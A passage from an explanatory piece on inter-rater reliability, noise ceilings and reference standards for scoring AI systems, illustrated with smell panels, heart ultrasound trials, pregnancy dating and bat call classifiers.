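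Comparing kappas across datasets is a bigger problem, because kappa depends on how common plumes are as well as on the analysts' skill. Suppose two analysts each catch 90% of real plumes and wrongly mark 5% of empty images, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.72 if half the images hold a plume and 0.23 if 2% do. Publishing the full table of counts is safer than publishing kappa alone.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups, with the same number of raters for every item. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items. If four of five people call a sample floral and one calls it woody, six of the ten pairs agree. The standard version allows only one category per item, but smell panellists often choose several words. *Measuring agreement among several raters* generalises the statistic to allow multiple categories per item. It also advises checking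 each category separately, because good agreement on some words can hide poor agreement on others.

Krippendorff's alpha suits panels in which each member rates only some of the items, since it tolerates missing ratings. It compares the average disagreement within items, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among items, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

It also works for graded ratings. On a numerical scale, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

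For measurements such as a volume or an intensity score, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variance of the ratings into real differences between items (σ²ₛ), raters' habits of scoring high or low (σ²ᵣ), and leftover error (σ²ₑ):

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

The consistency version leaves out σ²ᵣ, so a rater who always scores two points high does not lower it. With variances of 6, 2 and 2, consistency is 0.75 and absolute agreement is 0.60. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them reveals systematic differences between raters. An ICC published without its type is hard to interpret, since *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms, some for single ratings and some for averages.

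The ICC also depends on how varied the items are. If the error variance is 1 and raters do not differ systematically, the ICC is 0.89 for items with a variance of 8 and 0.33 for items with a variance of 0.5. On the scale that *Scoring reading parameters* uses, 0.89 counts as "good" agreement and 0.33 as "poor", though the raters' errors are equally large in both cases.

Bland-Altman limits avoid this by staying in the units of the measurement. The evaluator takes the difference between two readings of each item and calculates the mean difference *d̄* and its standard deviation *s*:

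limits of agreement = *d̄* ± 1.96 × *s*

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits. If one reader measures 2 millimetres more than another on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the limits are −3.9 and 7.9 millimetres. These limits are useful for comparing readers of heart scans because a doctor can judge whether a difference of 8 millimetres would change a treatment.

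### How noise in the reference caps a score

Treat a panel's average rating *Y* as a true score *T* plus noise. The true score here is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. The reliability of *Y*, written ρ, is the share of its variance that comes from the true score:

ρ = var(*T*) / var(*Y*)

Now compare a model's predictions *X* with the panel's average. If the noise is unrelated to the predictions and to the true score, it adds nothing to the covariance, so cov(*X*, *Y*) = cov(*X*, *T*). It does increase the spread of *Y*, which appears in the denominator of the correlation. Therefore

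corr(*X*, *Y*) = cov(*X*, *T*) / (σ_X × σ_Y) = corr(*X*, *T*) × σ_T / σ_Y = corr(*X*, *T*) × √ρ

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out this relation in 1904. His "correction for attenuation" divides an observed correlation by √ρ to estimate what the model would score against noiseless ratings. A perfect model has corr(*X*, *T*) = 1, so it scores √ρ, the noise ceiling.

Nobody needs to know the true scores to estimate ρ. If two equally large groups of raters have independent noise, the correlation between their averages equals the reliability of each average. Averaging over *n* raters divides the noise variance by *n*, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula, with ρ₁ as the reliability of one rater:

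ρₙ = *n*ρ₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ₁)

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of how safe a street looks in a photograph has a reliability of only 0.138. The ceiling on any score rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The number of raters needed depends on the task. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which uses human ratings of meaning, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

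Testing more items makes a score more precise but does not raise the limit set by agreement between raters. The same limit applies when language models do the rating. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four benchmarks on which language models grade other AI systems. On three of them, two judges with 30 test items gave more reliable results than one judge could give with any number of items. Part of the error comes from a judge's tendency to favor particular systems, and only adding more judges can average that out.

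### A panel of fifteen

Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 3. One rater's reliability is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so that rater correlates √0.25 = 0.50 with the truth. Averaging 15 raters reduces the noise variance to 3 / 15 = 0.2 and raises the reliability to 1 / 1.2 = 0.83. The ceiling on any score's correlation with that average is therefore √0.83 = 0.91.

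A rater from outside the panel correlates 0.50 × 0.91 = 0.46 with its average. A rater on the panel does better, because their own noise is part of the average. The covariance is 1 + 3/15 = 1.2, the rater's variance is 4 and the average's is 1.2, so the correlation is 1.2 / √(4 × 1.2) = 0.55. Add a model that correlates 0.60 with the truth:

| | Correlation with the truth | Correlation with the panel's average |
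|---|---|---|
| Rater outside the panel | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rater on the panel | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Model | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The model is better than any of these people, but it only ties with a panel member when that person is scored against an average that includes their own ratings. The Principal Odor Map study seems to have scored people this way. The fair method is to leave each person out in turn and score both the person and the model against the average of the other 14. The typical person then scores 0.45 and the model 0.54.

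Even if this model clearly beat the median person, that would not make it good, because one person's ratings are a poor measure of the true scores. The model explains 36% (0.60²) of the variation in the true scores, which by the Spearman-Brown formula makes it about as accurate as the average of 1.7 raters.

In *TasteBench*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) used the leave-one-out method on plant-based foods. Untrained tasters rated how closely products resembled meat or dairy, and models had to predict which of two products the panel found closer. Individual tasters agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077). But every product had at least 100 ratings, and the split-half reliability of the panel's ranking was 0.825, which Thomas and colleagues treat as an approximate ceiling. Guessing would pick the right product in 50% of pairs. The median taster did so in 65.0%,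 and the best model in 66.1% of the same pairs. The model's 95% interval runs from 60.4% to 71.6%, so the data don't show which is better. Across all pairs, the model scored 68.3%, equivalent to about two tasters.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides a check on the theory, using recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater and 0.98 for the raters' average. The formula for an outside rater predicts a correlation of √(0.37 × 0.98) = 0.60 with the average, and the measured value was 0.62. Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82 and beat 81% of the individual raters. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.73 for the median rater, so the scorer's lead over a typical rater may be smaller than the 0.62 suggests.

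### Agreement between people is not the ceiling

A good model can easily correlate better with the average of several raters than two raters correlate with each other, because averaging removes much of the raters' individual noise. In the panel example, two raters correlate at 0.25 with each other, while a perfect model correlates at 0.91 with the panel's average. Many researchers nonetheless assume that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for an automated scorer, but then compares its scorer with the raters' consensus.

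Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, proved the point for essay marks and tested it on two public benchmarks, using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a set of English learners' essays, the ceiling was 0.82. Pairs of human markers averaged 0.50, so a standard language model could beat them with 0.54 and still be far below the ceiling. A stronger published model had reached 0.69, on a somewhat different split of the data. On the other benchmark, human markers agreed better, at 0.75 against a ceiling of 0.93, so treating human agreement as the limit would have been a smaller mistake there.

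The same confusion occurs in research on smell. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024) defines its noise ceiling as the average correlation between each participant and the mean of all participants. This was 0.28 for one dataset, and the paper concludes that the models were already fairly close to the limit. But 0.28 is the score of a typical participant, and with about 50 raters and the assumptions of the panel example, a perfect model would score nearly 0.9. The organisers of the second DREAM challenge similarly took the correlation of 0.69 between two halves of its trials as the limit. If the full set of ratings served as the reference, its reliability was 2 × 0.69 / 1.69 = 0.82 and the ceiling was √0.82 = 0.90, so the models had much more room to improve than they would under a ceiling of 0.69.

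*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) avoids the confusion by giving one limit for a model as noisy as a typical person and another for an ideal model. Both limits are estimates and contain error. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, predictions exceeded the estimated limit in 176 of 1,012 cases, partly because the reliability estimates for some people were probably too low.

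### Shared errors and real differences

All these formulas assume that raters' errors are independent. Uto notes that a bias shared by the raters makes the real ceiling lower than the calculated one. Suppose each rater on the panel still has a total noise variance of 3, but 0.5 of it comes from an error that all raters share, such as a contaminant in the vial. The correlation between two raters rises from 0.25 to 1.5 / 4 = 0.38, and the apparent reliability of the 15-person average rises from 0.83 to 0.90. But the average's correlation with the truth falls from 0.91 to 0.77. A model that predicted the true values exactly would therefore score 0.77, while one that also reproduced the shared error would score 0.95.

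High agreement among AI raters needs the same caution. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had two human raters and five language models judge whether later research had answered 90 scientific questions. The humans barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a human. The kappas cannot show whether the models judged better than the humans or shared a habit.

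The models' consistency sometimes has a plausible explanation. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three human annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models disagreed in only 84. The annotators had often picked a single category where the instructions allowed several. This makes the models' answers more credible, but the evidence comes from reading the instructions, not from the agreement rate.

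Disagreement can also contain information. Suppose that 2 of the 3 units of noise variance in the original panel are stable personal differences, such as inherited receptors, and only 1 is momentary error. One person's ratings on two days would then correlate at 0.75, though two people's would still correlate at 0.25. The panel's average would correlate at 0.94 with its own average on another day, but at only 0.83 with the average of a new panel of 15. The test-retest figure of 0.80 for Lee and colleagues' panel is a same-panel correlation.

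Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used prediction to test whether differences between raters are real. If people's departures from the average were pure noise, a few of a person's ratings would not help predict the others. Higashi's model estimated each person's taste from 20 ratings and then predicted the rest. For the attractiveness of faces, the correlation between predictions and a person's remaining ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and for artworks the gain was about three times as large. For the pleasantness of odours there was no detectable gain. The differences in odour ratings may still be real, since the data covered only 55 people and the model had only crude chemical descriptions.

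Some disagreement between raters comes from the design of the rating task. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making raters choose one answer when they find several reasonable. If panelists may pick only one word for a sample that smells both floral and fruity, they will disagree even if they all perceive it identically. The remedy is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable, as smell panels already do. In a test with five commercial language models judging whether comments were toxic, the usual method, which compares judges with a single "correct" label, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's method.

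*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) shows how to credit a model for predicting the spread of answers where people really differ. It takes the majority answer as correct for questions with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.667. For questions below that level, it compares the model's probabilities with the proportions of people who gave each answer, partly with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences. For the musk that eight of fifteen panellists cannot smell, a model that is certain nobody will smell it gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.53)² + (0 − 0.47)² = 0.44, and one that predicts the eight-to-seven split gets 0, the best possible score.

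## Expert readers of medical ultrasound

A smell panel can average the judgments of fifteen people, but one or two specialists usually read a heart patient's ultrasound scan. Their readings are hard to check because two people shape the result. A sonographer, who operates the scanner, chooses where to hold the probe and at what angle. A reader, usually a doctor, then interprets a grainy image that the machine has computed from echoes. Someone who doubts the reading can review the recording but cannot change the angle it was taken from.

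### Measuring ejection fraction

Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that leaves it with each beat. Pellikka, She and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in Ejection Fraction Measured By Echocardiography, Gated Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography*, give the standard formula:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full

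A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 58%. Doctors use this number to make major treatment decisions. For example, they consider implanting a defibrillator when it is around 35%, and they may stop a course of chemotherapy if it drops modestly.

An ordinary heart scan shows flat slices, so the reader has to reconstruct the volumes. They pick the frames in which the ventricle looks fullest and emptiest and trace its inner wall in each. Software cuts the outline into a stack of thin discs of height *h*. With two views at right angles, each disc has two measured diameters, *a* and *b*, and the volume is

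volume = Σ (π/4) × *a* × *b* × *h*

Small tracing errors grow in this calculation. If the reader draws the contracted ventricle 5% too wide in both views, its calculated volume rises by 10%, from 50 to 55 millilitres, and the ejection fraction falls from 58% to 54%. The wall is often hard to see in patients with obesity or lung disease, as *Multimodal assessment of the left ventricular ejection fraction* notes, and a ventricle distorted by heart disease does not fit the assumed shape. Guidelines recommend measuring several beats, but busy laboratories often trace only one or estimate the ejection fraction by eye.

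### How far readers differ

Cole, Dhutia and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the real-world reproducibility of visual grading of left ventricular function*, measured how consistent estimates by eye are. They showed 35 readers 20 heart recordings twice each, in random order. The readers did not know that the recordings were repeated. They graded each heart on a five-step scale from "hyperdynamic" to "severely impaired" and estimated its ejection fraction.

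When readers graded the same recording twice, they gave it the same grade 68% of the time. In 18% of these pairs, they called the heart normal on one viewing and impaired on the other. Two different readers chose the same grade only about half the time.

The difference between a reader's two estimates of a heart's ejection fraction had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, while all the readers' estimates for one heart had a standard deviation of 8.3. These figures are not directly comparable, because a difference between two readings contains the error of both. The error of a single reading has a standard deviation of 7.6/√2, or 5.4 points. By that calculation, a reader's own inconsistency accounts for roughly 40% of the variance among readers (5.4²/8.3²), and lasting differences between readers account for the rest.

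More experienced readers were no closer to the group's average, but readers with formal accreditation were about 1.6 points closer. Readers also could not tell when to distrust themselves. Those who rated a picture as the best imaginable were only about 2.5 points closer to the average than those who rated it the worst. The study is a harsh test, since the readers saw a single view and generally spent less than a minute on it. But the blinded trial described below found a good deal of variation even with careful measurement.

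### More readers, or a different scan

The simplest remedy is to average several readings. If errors are independent, averaging three readers like Cole's would reduce the standard deviation from 8.3 points to 4.8, and reducing it to 2 would take about 17 readers. The readers must not see one another's answers. Cole and colleagues recommend a panel of mutually blinded readers as the reference for judging image quality, and the same reasoning applies to ejection fraction.

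Because specialists are expensive, many studies use adjudication, in which a senior expert or a small group of them settles the answer, often only when the first readers disagree. Limiting the expert to disagreements saves time, but it misses cases where both readers make the same mistake. In a consensus reading, the readers discuss the case until they agree. Discussion can correct an oversight, but a confident colleague can also talk the others out of a correct answer, and the single result doesn't show how much they disagreed.

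When AI help makes expert readers agree more, an evaluator cannot assume that their diagnoses have also improved. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin et al., 2026) used 200 scans that experts had adjudicated, half of them showing a severely narrowed aortic valve. An AI system identified all 100 severe cases. Five other cardiologists then read the scans with and without its help. They agreed with one another more with the AI's help, but their rates of diagnosis did not improve.

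All these remedies rely on the same ultrasound pictures, so removing an error in the pictures themselves takes a second kind of scan. Pellikka and colleagues used data from an international trial of patients with heart failure, many of whom had more than one type of scan within a few days. Separate specialist laboratories read the ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and nuclear scans without seeing each other's results.

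The ultrasound laboratory's traced measurements of ejection fraction differed by an average of only 2.7 points from its own estimates by eye, but by 7.3 points from the MRI results. The traced measurements and MRI results were within 5 points of each other in only 43% of the 204 patients. In a quarter of the patients, one method put the ejection fraction above 35% and the other at or below it. Scans done on the same day agreed no better, so changes in the patients' hearts are unlikely to explain the gap. Much of the error seems to arise before anyone reads the picture, or to be common to everyone who reads it.

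In Pellikka's study, the correlation between ultrasound and MRI was 0.49. In *Effects of Different LVEF Assessed by Echocardiography and CMR*, a study of 500 patients with a wide range of conditions, it was 0.87. Yet the differences between the two methods had a similar standard deviation in both studies, about 9 and 10 points. The correlation was lower in the first study because all the patients had weak hearts, so their true values varied less.

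The study of 500 patients also found a systematic error, with ultrasound giving results 5.9 points higher than MRI on average. The gap was only 0.3 points for hearts that MRI measured at 50% or more, which implies a gap of about 11 points for the rest. Sorting patients by their MRI result exaggerates this contrast, because hearts that MRI happens to underestimate end up in the low group. An AI system trained to match ultrasound readers at such a hospital would learn the same overestimate.

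MRI measurements also depend on the people who read the scans. *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction and Volumes* cites a study in which training reduced the variability between MRI readers from 7.2% to 3.7%. Laboratories also differ on whether they count the small muscles inside the ventricle as part of the cavity, so two scans can measure slightly different quantities under the same name. MRI is a useful second opinion because most of its errors have different causes from those of ultrasound, but a disagreement between the two does not prove that the ultrasound is wrong.

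### The blinded trial of AI against sonographers

In many hospitals, a sonographer makes the first measurement of ejection fraction and a cardiologist checks and corrects it. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI system could make the first measurement instead. The trial, at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, used scans from 2019 that the hospital's cardiologists had already read for patient care. The developers had trained the AI on 144,184 videos from Stanford, so it had never processed one from Cedars-Sinai.

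Twenty-five sonographers traced the ventricles. The researchers dropped 274 scans that were too poor to trace. For each of the other 3,495, they randomly chose whether a cardiologist would see the AI's tracing or the sonographer's. Ten cardiologists reviewed the scans in their usual software and adjusted the tracing where they thought it was wrong. To keep the source hidden, the researchers limited the AI to tracing one heartbeat, although it could trace every beat.

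The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the first reading by more than 5 points. The researchers also compared the cardiologist's final reading with the one in the patient's original report.

| | AI read first | Sonographer read first |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Cardiologist changed the first reading by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change to the first reading | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
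| Final reading more than 5 points from the original report | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Average distance between final reading and original report | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The trial aimed to show that the AI was not meaningfully worse than the sonographers, and the AI did better. Correcting the AI's readings also changed fewer decisions. Cardiologists moved a reading across the 35% line in 1.3% of the AI's scans and 3.1% of the sonographers'.

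After each scan, the cardiologists guessed who had made the first reading. They were right for 32% of the scans, wrong for 24% and unsure for 43%. The trial summarised this with Bang's blinding index, which for each group is

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all scans in the group

An index of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, and 1 means everyone identified the source every time. The two groups scored 0.075 and 0.088, well within the usual limit of 0.2. The blinding was good but not perfect, since the cardiologists were right in 57% of the cases where they guessed.

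### Accurate or merely acceptable?

Fewer corrections could mean that the AI measured the heart better, or only that cardiologists were content to leave its outlines alone. The second possibility is a concern because the trial's final readings were about 3 points from the first reading shown on screen but 6 to 7 points from a cardiologist's earlier reading of the same scan. People who see a number before making their own judgement tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A cardiologist may therefore approve a reading they would never have produced unaided, and the correction rate will miss many errors.

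The comparison with the original reports is better evidence, because the cardiologists who wrote them had not seen the trial's first readings. Starting from the AI's tracing brought cardiologists' final readings an average of 0.9 points closer to what another cardiologist had originally reported (95% interval 0.5 to 1.3). There would be little reason to expect this if the AI's only advantage were outlines that looked acceptable.

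It does not show that they came closer to the true ejection fraction. The AI learned from human readings, and cardiologists at two American hospitals may share habits, such as overestimating the ejection fraction of weak hearts. An AI that copied such a habit would still do well in both comparisons. Researchers could check the readings' accuracy by giving some of the patients an MRI scan. They could also put deliberately wrong tracings among the first readings and count how many the cardiologists caught.

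The trial's results are least informative about difficult scans. The AI's advantage disappeared when picture quality was poor, with an average correction of 4.2 points for the AI and 4.3 for the sonographers. The comparison also excluded the 274 scans that sonographers could not trace. A system can also appear more accurate if it gives no result for hard cases. In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*, automated software produced an ejection fraction for 61% of scans from a handheld device, whereas two expert readers managed 83% and 69%. Studies should report the share of scans measured alongside accuracy, and ideally score the AI and the human readers on the same scans.

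### Dating a pregnancy against an earlier scan

Estimating how far along a pregnancy is also relies on ultrasound, but here evaluators have a much better reference. Early in pregnancy, a sonographer can measure the fetus from head to bottom (the crown–rump length), and fetuses of the same age differ little in size at that stage. *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images* puts the precision of this early measurement at 3 to 7 days, compared with 7 to 10 days for later measurements up to 24 weeks. Once the early scan has fixed the age, evaluators can work out the age on any later date from the calendar, without relying on later images. For example, a fetus that was 9 weeks old on 1 March is 25 weeks old 112 days later.

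Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, used this reference to test whether AI could replace the sonographer's skill in both handling the probe and reading the images. They recruited 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and dated each pregnancy with an early scan. The women returned at randomly chosen times, and at each visit a health worker with one day's training moved a cheap handheld probe across the woman's abdomen in a set pattern, without seeing the ultrasound picture (a "blind sweep"). The AI estimated gestational age from the videos. A qualified sonographer then measured the fetus with a high-quality machine. Neither operator knew the age from the early scan.

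| Weeks of pregnancy | Women measured | Average error, novice with AI | Average error, sonographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 399 | 3.2 days | 3.0 days |
| 28–36 | 359 | 6.1 days | 7.1 days |
| 37–40 | 175 | 11.5 days | 9.1 days |

In the first period, the main test, the difference was well within the two-day margin the researchers set in advance. It was less favourable to the AI among women with a body mass index of 30 or more, at 0.7 days. In many clinics, the alternative to the AI is no sonographer at all, and estimates based on the woman's last menstrual period were off by 7.4 days on average.

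The later rows show why the independent reference matters. If Stringer's team had taken the sonographer's measurement on the day as the truth, the AI would have been penalized between 28 and 36 weeks for being closer to the right age than the sonographer was. Near term, the sonographers' nine-day error would have gone undetected. Comparing both methods with the early scan showed that both failed near term, and Stringer and colleagues advise against using the tool at that stage.

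The early scan is still read by a human, however. Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, estimated the error in such readings. In 285 pregnancies, two sonographers independently measured the crown–rump length, and an operator used an AI system twice. The AI's estimates differed from the sonographers' average by about 2.1 days. A statistical model that treated the true age as unknown, and the sonographers' measurements as imperfect, put the AI's error at 1.8 days and the error of a single crown–rump measurement at 0.8 days. Removing an error of 0.8 days would hardly change Stringer's comparison, lowering 3.2 days to about 3.1 if the error is independent of the AI's.

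But the model assumes that crown–rump length gives the right age on average, and repeated measurements cannot show that a particular fetus is large for its age. Both sonographers will measure such a fetus correctly but overestimate its age. A known date of conception avoids this error. Women who had conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) could have provided a small check of this kind, but Eisenkolb and colleagues excluded the 22 in their sample.

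The study that produced Stringer's AI enrolled 4,695 women and set aside a test group of 47 who had conceived by IVF. The AI's average error was 2.8 days and the sonographers' was 3.6. The group was too small to establish which was better, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI's good scores merely reflect errors it shares with early scans.

Later work has extended the method to other places and systems. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports a 2026 test of a Google system on 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi, in which the AI was off by 4.2 days and standard clinical assessment by 4.5. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a planned study of 969 women in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa that will compare midwives using AI with a sonographer's measurements. Such studies are needed because most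 of the evidence comes from rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* cites a review in which only one of 17 studies came from a low- or middle-income country.

Once an AI has passed a test of this kind, hospitals can use it to check people's work. Viswanathan, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning to estimate gestational age from fly-to cineloop videos*, developed an AI that estimates gestational age from the short videos sonographers record while measuring a fetus. A large gap between the AI's estimate and the one based on the sonographer's measurements suggests a careless measurement. The researchers tested the tool by adding random errors to the human measurements.

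### References in recent trials and foundation models

Some recent trials use reference diagnoses established before the test began. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, a randomised trial, 58 sonographers scanned 78 pregnant women with or without an AI that selects the standard views and takes measurements. Doctors had already diagnosed heart disease in 26 of the fetuses and confirmed normal hearts in the others, and the sonographers did not know which were which. Sensitivity was 89% with the AI and 82% without it. Because there were only 26 cases of heart disease, the interval for the difference is wide, from −16 to +31 percentage points. Even with a good reference, the trial therefore does not show whether the AI helped sonographers find more disease.

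Most trials of heart measurement still use human readers. *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time* (Sun, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with a sonographer on 40 scans, and cardiologists adjudicated the reference. The review *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.90 between the AI and that reference for ejection fraction. It also describes a larger validation on 602 scans and 23 measurements, in which the AI disagreed with each of three human readers less than the readers disagreed with one another.

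The test is fairly easy to pass, so the result is not proof of superior accuracy. If readers have independent errors with variance *s*², the difference between two readers has variance 2*s*². The difference between a reader and an AI with error variance *m*² has variance *m*² + *s*². The AI therefore passes whenever *m*² is smaller than *s*², meaning that its errors vary less than one reader's. The result supports using the AI in place of a reader, and that may be enough for a hospital's purposes.

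The newest systems are foundation models, which developers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks. *EchoJEPA* (2026) learned from 18 million heart videos by predicting an abstract description of missing parts of a video, which worked better than predicting the pixels. *EchoDino* (2026) learned from children's scans without labels, yet outperformed the other methods tested at estimating adults' ejection fraction. Such training reduces the need for expert labels, but developers still need a reference to score the results against. For ejection fraction, that reference is normally a clinician's reading.

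In He's trial, two cardiologists' readings of the same scan differed by 6.3 to 7.2 points on average. If their errors are independent and equally large, each reading is about 4.5 to 5 points from the average of many such readings, and a perfect model scored against one reading would appear to be wrong by that much. A model with a lower error may have had cleaner labels, or may have learned the habits of the readers who supplied them.

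*EchoAlign* (2026) warns that heart models can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the scanner's settings or the patient's other illnesses. The developers trained their model to connect each part of the heart with the passage of the report that describes it, using only views in which that part is visible. They then tested the model on 470,000 videos in ten outside datasets from more than 25 medical centres. Testing at many centres is a good way to catch a model that relies on one hospital's scanner, but it is much less likely to catch an error that cardiologists everywhere make. To catch that kind of error, the evaluator needs MRI or another measurement that does not start from the same echoes.

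## Ultrasonic animal calls made visible and audible

Bats navigate by calling at frequencies too high for people to hear and listening for the echoes. Ecologists leave recorders outdoors for months, for example at proposed wind farm sites, and software identifies the species in each recording. Neuroscientists use similar software to find and count the ultrasonic calls of laboratory mice and rats. As with a heart scan, people can check these programs against the signal only through a visible or audible rendering of it. But someone can sometimes catch a bat and identify it by its fur, wings or DNA, without using the sound.

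### Slowed sound, divided sound and spectrograms

The simplest rendering is slowed playback, also called time expansion. At a tenth of the original speed, calls between 20 and 120 kilohertz play at 2 to 12 kilohertz, well within human hearing. This keeps everything the microphone recorded, but a ten-hour night takes a hundred hours to hear. Field detectors that work this way hold only one to three seconds of sound in memory, according to *Comparison of typical acoustic sampling technologies*, a page by the detector manufacturer ecoObs. Listeners also need to know whether a file has already been slowed. In *ChiroEcho*, Ghani, Eversteijn and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 11,517 European recordings, including some historical ones stored at reduced speed. Listing the wrong speed for a file would make every frequency in it wrong by a factor of ten.

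A frequency-division detector works in real time, putting out one wave for every ten that arrive, so a 50-kilohertz call becomes a 5-kilohertz call of the same length. Because many bat calls last only a few thousandths of a second, the listener hears little more than a click, and its loudness can be misleading.

A related method, zero-crossing analysis, stores only the moments at which the sound wave changes sign. SonoBat's *zero crossing* points out that this discards the call's loudness and its weaker harmonics (tones at multiples of the main frequency). SonoBat has a commercial interest because it sells software that uses the full recording, but independent researchers had similar doubts. *Time-Expansion and Zero-Crossing Period Meter Systems Present Significantly Different Views* (Fenton, Bouchard and colleagues, 2001) advised against using zero-crossing systems to describe bat calls.

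Most checking today relies on the spectrogram, a picture with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. Software cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows, calculates the strength of each frequency in each window and draws the result as one column. The picture normally leaves out phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. The length of the window also limits what the picture can show:

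smallest visible difference in frequency ≈ 1 / length of window

For rat calls, *Deep learning algorithms reveal increased social activity in rats* used windows of 3.2 milliseconds, which separate tones about 310 hertz apart but blur together anything that happens within a single window. The windows overlapped by 90%, so a new column of the spectrogram began every 0.32 milliseconds. This overlap smooths the picture but doesn't sharpen it, because each column still covers 3.2 milliseconds.

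Now suppose a bat's call sweeps from 80 down to 40 kilohertz in 4 milliseconds. During a 3.2-millisecond window the pitch falls by 32 kilohertz, so the column shows a tall smear. A shorter window reduces the smear but separates frequencies less well. At a window of about 0.32 milliseconds, the blur from the falling pitch and the blur from the short window are equal, at roughly 3 kilohertz each, so no window length draws this call as a thin line.

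The network may also receive a coarser picture than the one a person inspects. In *Effects of interpulse-interval variation on deep-learning classification of bat vocalizations*, Eversteijn, Ghani and colleagues (2026) chose their spectrogram settings by eye to keep the shape of the calls clear. For one of their two networks, the software then reduced 1,025 frequency steps to 128 rows, each covering about 1 kilohertz.

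### Labels written from spectrograms

Developers usually get training labels from people who read spectrograms. *Teaching Models to Listen to Bats* (Meramo, 2025) gives the example of BSG-BATS, an open website where anyone can mark the calls in a recording. Its first classifier was trained on just over 4,000 ten-second recordings of 21 European species. Annotators who cannot tell similar species apart can choose a "phonic group" that contains them all, which keeps guesses out of the training data.

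Fritsch and Bruckner (2014), in *Operator bias in software-aided bat call identification*, tested how far bat specialists agree when they review the same recordings. They gave 21 specialists the same 3,459 call sequences from 12 sites in Austria, with the same list of species proposed by software, and asked which species were plausible. The most experienced specialists accepted a median of 43% of the proposed species, and those with intermediate experience accepted 71%. Even at sites with many recordings, the specialists' lists remained about 20% dissimilar. Nobody had independently identified the bats, so the study cannot show whether the most experienced specialists were right or merely cautious.

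Some label errors have nothing to do with hearing or sight. Eversteijn's team discovered after their tests that two of their species labels, with 20 and 11 recordings, were the old and new scientific names for the serotine bat. Their networks had been learning to separate recordings of the same species, so any success would have come from differences in place, equipment or recording conditions.

### Tests on bats of known species

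A better reference comes from identifying the animal itself. *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species* (Solick, Hopp and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of bats that researchers had identified in the hand before release, or in flight under a spotlight. Genetics can help with species that look alike. *Rediscovery of the critically endangered Hill's horseshoe bat* reports a survey in Rwanda that measured captured bats, compared a subset of the identifications with DNA and recorded the calls on release. *The soundscape of swarming* took its species labels from camera-trap photographs synchronised with the sound.

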